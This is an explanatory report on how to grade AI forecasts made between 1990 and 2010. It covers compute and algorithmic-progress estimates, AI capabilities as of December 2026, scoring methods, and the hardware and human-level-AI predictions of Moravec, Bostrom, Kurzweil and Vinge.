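In distillation, a related technique, developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so it overstates the efficiency of the whole process.

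### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Until 2024, most of the compute for a language model went into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. In September of that year, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI trained them with a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer or run a test.

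Progress then sped up. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. *RL environments and RL for science*, by the commercial analysts SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o. It attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains solely to training done after pretraining.

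Further training complicates the link between compute and ability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on further training a smaller model. A grader who looked only at total training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be weaker. But reinforcement learning also needs a lot of compute, and reasoning models cost more to run because they write so much before answering.

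### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by asking how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. If it needs a tenth as much, the efficiency gain is tenfold. Multiplying this gain by the compute used gives "effective compute", the amount the old method would have needed for the same result.

Researchers commonly use published models to estimate the yearly gain in one of two ways. They either choose a level of performance and track the least compute used to reach it, or fit a statistical model relating performance to compute and date. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied the statistical method to 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) began by putting models tested on different benchmarks onto a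 common scale. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the models that used the least compute at each level of performance.

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2× to 50× across model families |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16× or 60× | Depends on how one averages the trends |

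In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 estimate, calls this evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers rarely publish their training compute, and some trend lines rest on a handful of models. A trend based only on Grok 4 and GPT-5, which came out about a month later and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, would imply an efficiency gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million, over a year. The statistical models can also treat all developers as equally skilled at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the growth rate estimated in 2024 as much as nine times too high. Ho's best guess is a gain of 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

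Similar estimates can also mislead when they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a gain of about 3× a year, like the first two rows of the table, but it measured the cost of running models, using the fall in prices for openly available models after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this gain came mostly from distillation, which makes existing abilities cheaper without necessarily improving the best models.

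### Why credit is hard to divide

If a laboratory uses 100 times as much compute as before, along with a method that makes compute ten times as effective, its effective compute rises 1,000-fold. Removing the extra compute would reduce this total by 99%, and removing the method would reduce it by 90%, so crediting each factor with the loss its removal would cause gives shares that add up to 189%. Measuring the gains on a logarithmic scale gives shares that add up to 100%, with two-thirds for compute and one-third for the method. But this division assumes that the method would have been just as effective with the original amount of compute. If it would have given only a twofold gain there, part of its tenfold gain depends on the extra compute.

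Gundlach and colleagues began with a small modern transformer and replaced its components one at a time with older versions, measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains since the LSTM gave 21.7×, but the combined gain was only 7.9× because some improvements overlapped.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a lower loss it needed 29 times as much, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to a large 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gave these contributions:

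| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers scaled by the 2020 laws | 352× |
| Dividing compute by the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. A developer still working with 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20×, less than the 32× that hardware gives over ten years if it doubles every two. Much of what looks like a stream of inventions may therefore be a few inventions that became more valuable as budgets grew.

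Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the scale in the table, so a small error in the slope would change the total a great deal. The total is also below the 22,000× that the 2024 Epoch AI study implies for 2012 to 2023. They suggest that better data, or many small improvements that they didn't test, could explain the difference.

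Patel and Han tested the data explanation directly. They took a representative training method and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain, while replacing the method gave a 3.7-fold gain. Here too, multiplying the separate gains overstates the total. The product is 44-fold, but the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

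One of these experiments credits the transformer and the other credits data, but they tested different changes. Patel and Han started from the 2019 method used for GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest change in Gundlach and colleagues' account. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Patel and Han also warn that efficiency is probably the wrong measure of what better methods contributed. Many of these methods made it possible to use more compute by keeping very large training runs from failing.

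### What AI can do in December 2026

AI is now strongest where answers can be checked. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems with checkable answers. When forecasters were asked about it around the end of 2024, the best models solved 2% of the problems. Epoch AI recorded 40.7% a year later. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98% on the hardest part of the set. OpenAI also reported that the model had helped solve long-open math problems.

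AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's systems can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the company's research priorities and judge the results.

The evaluation group METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a length of about 12 hours for the best model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to test that model properly. It added longer ones in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that the best models can now finish tasks of about a working week. The length was doubling every 3.6 months, about half the earlier doubling time.

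Equal steps on the time-horizon scale differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

Performance on everyday work is lower. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours. A working week is at least ten times as long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. Those based on METR's tests were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real tasks are often less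 clearly defined than test problems, which probably explains much of the difference.

AI models' reliability and judgement remain weak. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks from the authors' organisation, such as graphic design and planning research. The two best models scored 65% on average. Newer models came out soon afterwards, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

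Whether this counts as human-level AI depends partly on the definition. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether AI matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and answers "almost". If human-level AI must be able to do a person's intellectual work in general, the results on real jobs suggest that it has not arrived. A grader should use each forecaster's own definition, fixed in advance, because models are now close enough to human level that a small change in wording can change the grade.

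### Which forecasts have expired

Few of the best-known dates from 1990 to 2010, or from Moravec's 1988 book, have passed.

| Forecast | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: a $10 million computer with the brain's power | Before 2010 | Expired |
| Vinge, 1993: means to create superhuman intelligence, from his abstract | 2023 | Expired |
| Moravec, 1988: human equivalence, on the better-supported reading | 2028 | Open |
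| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence, from the body of his essay | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1988: a $1,000 computer with the brain's power | 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1999: human-level machines | 2040 | Open |
| 41% of answers at AI@50: more than 50 years | After 2056 | Open |

An auditor can grade the causal links behind a forecast while its date is still unresolved, because many of those links concern things that have already happened. An optimistic date such as Kurzweil's 2029 can't be proved wrong until the end of that year, but a sceptical answer such as "more than 50 years" would be proved wrong as soon as human-level AI arrived. We can therefore learn little about which group was closer to the truth by counting only the failures as of 2026.

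### Facts for the grader

Settled:

- Training compute for the largest known runs rose about ten-billion-fold between 2010 and 2025, far more than falling chip prices alone would have allowed.
- The leading systems are neural networks that learn from data. Their developers did not write their knowledge by hand or copy it from a scanned brain.
- Measured progress sped up after developers began large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

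Disputed:

- The yearly rate of algorithmic progress, for which 2× to 50× is a reasonable range.
- How much of that progress came from better data, and how much depended on larger training runs.
- How well the length of test tasks reflects performance at work.

Still open:

- Whether AI will become as good at open-ended work as it is at problems with checkable answers.
- Whether methods would keep improving quickly if training compute stopped growing.
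- Whether human-level AI will arrive by the dates that Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge gave.

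## Grading each link separately from the date

Each link in a forecast belongs to one of the five parts of a causal model, so a grader has five questions to ask:

- Driver: did the named input contribute much to the progress that followed?
- Growth: did it increase at about the stated rate?
- Threshold: did the stated amount turn out to be enough?
- Conversion: did the driver turn into ability in the way the forecaster described?
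- Delay: did the remaining work take about as long as the forecaster allowed?

Four grades are enough for the answers.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Held | Events matched the claim as stated |
| Held in part | The direction was right, but the amount, timing or cause differed noticeably |
| Failed | Events contradicted the claim |
| Not yet testable | The date or condition has not arrived, or the evidence does not exist |

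Numerical links also need cut-offs. An auditor might grade a threshold as holding if it is within a factor of two of the true figure, and as partly holding if it is within a factor of ten. Doubling times need tighter limits, because an error in them grows with the length of the forecast. Other cut-offs would also work, provided the auditor writes them down before looking at the outcome.

The grader grades the date separately and last. Of the two invented translation forecasters, the linguist gets "held" for her date and "failed" for her driver. The engineer gets "failed" for his date and his threshold, since the task took 32 times as much text as he had allowed, but "held" for his driver, growth rate and conversion step.

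Some growth claims are already wrong when the forecaster makes them. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, puts the actual gain at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. A grader should therefore check the starting figures as well as the later trend.

### Conditional and vague claims

A conditional claim can't be tested until its condition is met. Armstrong and colleagues give an example from Hanson, who argued in 1994 that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. Today's employment figures can't confirm or refute this, because nobody has built such an AI.

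A harder case is Vinge's warning that hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s if single neurons compute far more than most people believed. Progress continued, but this shows that neurons are simpler than that only if Vinge's conditional was true, and engineers might have kept improving chips however much neurons compute. The conditional stays ungraded until someone settles how much a single neuron computes.

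Vague claims are a bigger problem. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. He notes that a grader can still judge an imprecise forecast if every reasonable reading leads to the same grade. Otherwise, the grader should record a grade for each reading.

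Some claims are compatible with any outcome. Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". If it never happens, a defender can say it was impossible all along. The grader should list such a sentence as uncheckable and look for a firmer claim nearby, in this case Vinge's claim that competition will keep governments from stopping the work.

Even a purely philosophical argument may suggest concrete predictions. John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980 holds that a program could behave exactly like a person without understanding anything, so it sets no limit on what machines can do. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew two predictions from the intuitions around it. The first was that symbolic AI would not succeed, because its builders mistook labelled symbols for understanding. Armstrong and colleagues judged this correct. The second was that a team using brain-like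 components would beat an equally good team using ordinary computers, which they thought was too early to judge in 2014. The leading systems of 2026 run on ordinary chips, but no such contest has taken place, so the second prediction still can't be tested.

Forecasters can avoid these problems by making predictions that are easy to grade. In *Predictions scorecard*, Brooks used three labels for his January 2018 predictions: "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, or not in his lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050. He sometimes gave a prediction both a "no earlier than" and a "by" date, which set a window. A "no earlier than" date is especially useful for sceptics, because their prediction can be shown to be wrong if the event happens sooner.

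### Combining the links

Grades for necessary links should not be averaged. If four of them held and the fifth failed, the forecaster's mechanism failed.

Before the outcome is known, the chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the links' probabilities, so five independent links at 80% each give 33%. When links are not independent, the probability for each link should be the chance that it holds given that the earlier ones did. If a single cause made all five succeed or fail together, the chance for the whole chain would be 80%.

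Grading each link lets us update the forecast's probability as evidence comes in. Once three of the five independent links have held, the chance that all five will hold rises to 0.8², or 64%, because the two remaining links each have an 80% chance. If any link has failed, the chance drops to zero.

Alternative routes raise the total, but by less when they share links. The figures below again give each link an independent 80% chance.

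| Structure | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One chain of five links | 33% |
| The same chain with a backup for one link | 39% |
| Two chains that share two links | 49% |
| Two entirely separate chains | 55% |

In the second row, the backup raises the probability of one link to 1 − 0.2², or 96%. If AI arrives by a backup that the forecaster never mentioned, the original link is still graded "failed".

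### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster who gives a probability can receive a numerical score. The most common is the Brier score, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster gave an event a 1% chance and it happened, the Brier score is 0.98 and the logarithmic score is 4.6. If the forecaster gave it no chance, the Brier score is 1 and the logarithmic score is infinite.

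Both rules reward forecasters for stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a Brier score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.25 by claiming 90%.

Few texts from 1990 to 2010 allow either score. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence, and that words such as "likely" can stand for very different probabilities. Vinge said he would be "surprised" if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. If 2030 passes without it, a grader who reads "surprised" as 90% confidence in that window will give him a Brier score of 0.81, while one who reads it as 60% will give him 0.36.

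The median answer among AGI-09 participants gave a 10% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2020. None did, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.01. But a single score is little evidence of skill, since anyone who gave a 0% chance would have received a perfect score of zero.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

The best grading exercise for a forecaster of the period covers Kurzweil's 1999 book, and it shows how much grades depend on the grader.

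Armstrong recruited the volunteers online to rate the 172 statements about 2009. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, 18 people volunteered and nine finished. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they chose, from ten to all 172, on a five-point scale. They made 531 ratings: 27% true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false, 32% false and 11% undecided.

Armstrong's instructions are worth copying. He allowed two extra years, until 2011, for predictions to come true, and told the volunteers not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. He also asked them to consider whether someone who believed a prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

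A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, rated the statements more harshly. Its members chose which statements to rate and did not work blind. The results post, also titled *Assessing Kurzweil*, reports that they rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. In an earlier self-assessment of 108 predictions, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he called 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct.

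| Grader | Predictions | Right or mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% |

Lateness doesn't explain the gap between 86% and 42%. Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for predictions he thought were only a few years early, and without those he still scores 78%. The volunteers had also allowed two extra years. Most of the disagreement seems to be about what the words mean. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted phones in shirt pockets and music players worn as pins. He argued that critics were reading "personal computer" as a marketing category. He has a point about the term, but a phone in a pocket is not embedded in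 clothing.

Kurzweil also complained that critics picked out his failures and ignored the rest. Grading every prediction avoids this, but the graders must still agree on what counts as one prediction. A volunteer in the 2013 exercise described a pair of statements, that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would remain conventional. The volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Counted separately, the two give 50%, although the only ambitious part was wrong. Another commenter pointed out that many statements depend on the same trend in computing and so are right or wrong together.

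Luu found an even lower share of predictions accurate, 7%, when grading a Wikipedia list that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited to support the 86% figure. The volunteers graded a different list under different rules, so the two results can't be compared directly.

For 2019, 34 volunteers made 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% were true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The volunteers often disagreed. The standard deviation of each statement's ratings on the five-point scale averaged 0.97, compared with 2 for an even split between "true" and "false". The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all rated false.

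Later grades can help separate a wrong delay from a wrong growth rate. Suppose most of the predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. If Kurzweil was ten years early throughout, his predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029. If he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does, they should take until 2039. Graders should therefore date their grades and grade the predictions again later.

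### Grading Vinge's forecast of 1993

The table shows a grade for each link in Vinge's AI route as of December 2026. It adds a row for the main cause of progress, because hardware could keep improving without being that cause.

| Link | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware is the main driver | Held in part | Computing power mattered greatly, but most of its growth since 2010 came from higher spending |
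| Hardware keeps improving | Held | Chips improved throughout, though unevenly in recent years |
| Hardware becomes substantially more powerful than a brain | Held, by Moravec's estimate | By 2010 the fastest machines had a hundred times the power in his 1988 estimate |
| Developers find the software after many false starts | Held in part | Trained models do much intellectual work, but remain weak at open-ended jobs |
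| A machine can be intelligent at all | Held in part | Models solve problems that had defeated experts, but no agreed test shows whether one is "awake" |
| Human-equivalent machines soon lead to better ones | Not yet testable | No machine yet matches people in general |
| No government or custom stops the work | Held | Developers have kept going |
| Networks and interfaces improve | Held | Both improved greatly |

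Two grades could easily change. Vinge's 2010 notes cited petaflop computers, which do a thousand trillion operations a second, as a sign that hardware was on schedule. But a grader who takes seriously the workshop minority's view of neurons would mark the brain comparison "not yet testable". The last row also needs care, because the internet helped AI mainly by supplying training text, while Vinge expected networks and their users to become intelligent together. The link held, but he shouldn't get credit for foreseeing how the internet would help.

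The delay can't receive a grade, since Vinge gave no length for it. By Moravec's estimate, it has already lasted at least sixteen years.

Vinge also thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI alone. The AI route has gone further, but neither has reached the goal, and many of the best tools for extending people's abilities are now AI models. This claim can't be tested yet either.

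None of the necessary links has failed, so the mechanism could still be correct, although the step from human-equivalent to superhuman machines remains untested. The 2023 date in the abstract failed, and the window ending in 2030 can't be tested yet.

*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprints the essay with notes from 2003, in which Vinge admits that it missed what he then considered the strongest objection, that people might build the hardware but never manage to organise it. He half-jokingly proposed that the effectiveness of software grows at most with the logarithm of the hardware's power. This mechanism deserves a grade too, and "held in part" seems right. The scaling laws describe something similar, since developers must multiply their compute for each equal step of improvement. But developers kept multiplying it every year, so the stagnation he described did not follow.

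### How grading goes wrong

Hindsight makes vague statements look precise. Armstrong's example is the sentence "Two mighty towers will fall", which now seems to describe the attacks of September 11, 2001. Before the attacks, it might have meant that two institutions would decline, or that someone would film Tolkien's *The Two Towers*.

Graders' admiration or dislike of an author affects how generously they read a forecast. They may also not know which products exist. Critics marked Kurzweil's prediction of a translating telephone as a failure, but he says several such applications were on sale for phones by December 2009.

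A third mistake is to credit a forecast's mechanism because its outcome came true. Kurzweil predicted that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely by 2019. That was false in 2019 and became true for a time in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology made remote meetings possible but did not cause the change on its own. Graders could make the same mistake if human-level AI arrives in 2029, the date Kurzweil predicted. They can avoid it by judging his causal links before then.

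A procedure like this one reduces all three risks:

1. One person writes out the links, their possible readings and the numerical cut-offs, and removes the author's name and the forecast date.
2. Two graders receive the links in different random orders, along with the same record of events.
3. Each works alone and writes a reason for every grade.
4. They compare results, correct factual mistakes, and publish any disagreements that remain.
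5. Only then does anyone grade the date.

It also helps to record how hard each claim was to predict. *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022) describes how Arb Research graded forecasts by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb rated each forecast's difficulty from 1, for something generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time.

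A language model can serve as a cheap extra grader. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a model extract predictions from an Asimov article and grade them on a simple points scale, since he considers Brier scores inappropriate for such texts. Ten of the predictions it extracted matched Arb's, and it gave seven of those the same score as Arb did. Newer models would probably do better, but they have been trained on much commentary about Kurzweil and Vinge, so removing an author's name may not be enough to blind them.

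## Forecasts based on computing power

Forecasters in this group estimated how many operations the brain carries out each second, then extended the trend in computing prices to predict when a machine could do as many. Moravec, Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most detailed forecasts of this kind. Their estimates of the brain's computing power differ by up to a factor of a thousand, and they disagreed about how fast computing power would grow.

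### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reworked the retina calculation from his 1988 book. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection. A computer doing the retina's job would therefore run:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

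Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he compared weights instead. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, and he rounded the result up to 100 million MIPS.

The estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second is for efficient programs that do the same job as brain tissue. Simulating the tissue itself would take more. The estimate allows 1,000 operations a second for each of 100 billion neurons, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He was relying on programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

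Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so one would have needed about 3 million MIPS to keep up, which is one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, and he took the close match as support for the estimate.

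The comparison with Deep Blue is weak support because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. If Deep Blue had needed only 300,000 MIPS, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have seemed just as plausible.

Other researchers questioned Moravec's extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain in a published exchange, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998). Anders Sandberg pointed out that the retina is a flat, highly optimized structure, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He preferred to compare numbers of neurons, and put the brain's at 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina's. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's estimate might be too small, but this ratio would imply that it was too large. He separately estimated 10¹⁶ operations a second from the signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex. Moravec replied that volume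 was the better guide, since evolution can build one large neuron as easily as two small ones. He accepted that the retina might be unusual, but said the resulting error could go in either direction.

Moravec had already raised his threshold twice. In his 2004 account of his predictions, he recalls estimating 10¹² operations a second in the 1970s, 10¹³ in the 1988 book and 10¹⁴ in the late 1990s. His date for cheap hardware that met the threshold stayed near 2030 because he found that computing prices had begun to fall faster.

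### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

The brain's computing power matters to a forecast only if a shortage of computing power was holding AI back. Moravec's main evidence that it was came from the history of the field. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful, but the computers running AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank as fast as prices. Researchers went from machines costing millions of dollars in the 1960s to workstations costing about $10,000 in the late 1980s, which ran at much the same speed.

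By 1990, a basic personal computer costing $1,000 provided 1 MIPS. Researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper, so as the price of computing kept falling, they got faster machines. A typical AI program ran on 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In those years, programs began to recognize speech and steer vehicles across the country.

Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs kept improving throughout the years when most AI research was stuck at 1 MIPS. Moravec attributes the improvement to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

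One of Hanson's two objections was that Moravec had not said whose computer mattered. If progress depended on the best machine that any AI researcher had, the speed of a typical workstation was irrelevant, and some groups had owned parallel supercomputers called Connection Machines. Moravec replied that in 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on the computer on his desk.

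Hanson's other objection was that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, were unrepresentative, because they came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided for seeming to need so much computing. Those researchers had picked problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and faster machines might do little for such problems. Moravec replied that human intuition needs both enormous computing power and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computing power. He still thought that, under the conditions of 1998, computing was "the pacing factor for AI".

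Hanson had found a gap in the argument, but Moravec's paper already filled part of it. At 1 MIPS, Moravec wrote, the best programs are carefully written by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program has so many parameters that a learning procedure sets them better than an overworked programmer can. Programs for reading printed text had followed this path. In the late 1980s, they ran on 10-MIPS computers and used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. After 100 MIPS became common, developers produced programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the newest ones learned everything that way.

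Later developers used computing power to extract knowledge from data, so the two limits that Hanson separated turned out to be closely connected. Moravec's forecast of growing reliance on learning is one of the most successful links in the causal models of the period. He was less clear about the source of the data, much of which he expected to come from robots.

### Bostrom's hardware dates

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. For his lower threshold he used Moravec's 10¹⁴. For the upper one he assumed that a program would have to simulate every neuron, and multiplied:

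10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits a signal

The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷. He then assumed that computing power would double every 12 or 18 months, so his dates are easy to recompute.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | Start of 2004 | Start of 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
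| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | End of 2013 | End of 2021 | 2015 to 2024 |

His published dates are up to about two years later than the dates his arithmetic gives. They apply to the world's best supercomputers, and he allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines as powerful. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, which is a separate link in the causal model.

Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012, so his entire upper range fell after the period in which he trusted the trend. In a note added in 2008, he explained that he had set out the case for superintelligence by 2033 but considered it less than 50% likely.

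### Kurzweil's accelerating trend

Kurzweil expected the growth rate itself to keep rising. According to Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he calculated that computer speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year when he wrote. He saw this as an instance of a general "Law of Accelerating Returns", by which the time between important advances in an evolving system keeps shrinking.

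Kurzweil set his threshold by counting the brain's connections. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says a hundred trillion connections compute at once, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and predicts that $1,000 will buy that much computing power in about twenty years. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* gave the year as 2019. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the mathematical appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, lowers the estimate to 10¹⁶ calculations a second and gives around 2023 as the date when a $1,000 computer would match it.

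Kurzweil expected human-level AI to come a few years after the hardware, with engineers getting the software by scanning the brain and working out its methods. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes him as expecting computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, once both the hardware and the software were ready. IEEE Spectrum reported that he bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that this would happen by 2029.

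Both books gave 2029 as the date for a working mind, but the date for cheap hardware moved from 2019 to 2023. The time allowed for turning that hardware into a mind therefore fell from ten years to six. An auditor should record the two versions separately because their delays differ.

### How the hardware forecasts turned out

Most of the hardware forecasts did well. The table includes the two from Moravec's 1988 book, which used his earlier estimate of 10¹³.

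| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ for $10 million | Before 2010 | Virginia Tech built such a machine for about $6 million in 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ for $1,000 | 2030 | A $699 graphics card passed it in 2017 |
| Bostrom: a supercomputer with 10¹⁴ | 2004 to 2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ in 2005 |
| Bostrom: an AI laboratory with 10¹⁴ | By 2014 to 2018 | Nvidia delivered a machine with 1.7 × 10¹⁴ to OpenAI in 2016 |
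| Bostrom: a supercomputer with 10¹⁷ | 2015 to 2024 | The US machine Summit reached 1.2 × 10¹⁷ in 2018 |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ in a home computer | Before 2030 | A $999 graphics card reached 5.6 × 10¹³ in 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | About 2023 | The same card falls short by a factor of about 180 |

Moravec wrote in April 2004 that several supercomputers could already do more than 10¹³ operations a second, including the Virginia Tech machine, which was built from 1,100 Macintosh computers. Yudkowsky's date of 2008 is therefore too late.

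These comparisons are only approximate. The supercomputer figures are for high-precision arithmetic, the consumer cards use lower precision, and OpenAI's machine used lower precision still. Moravec counted instructions rather than arithmetic operations, and the price of a graphics card leaves out the rest of the computer it needs. AI programs can often work with very low precision, which favors Kurzweil's forecast. But even at the lowest precision Nvidia advertises for it, the $999 card does about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, less than a fifth of what he forecast for 2023.

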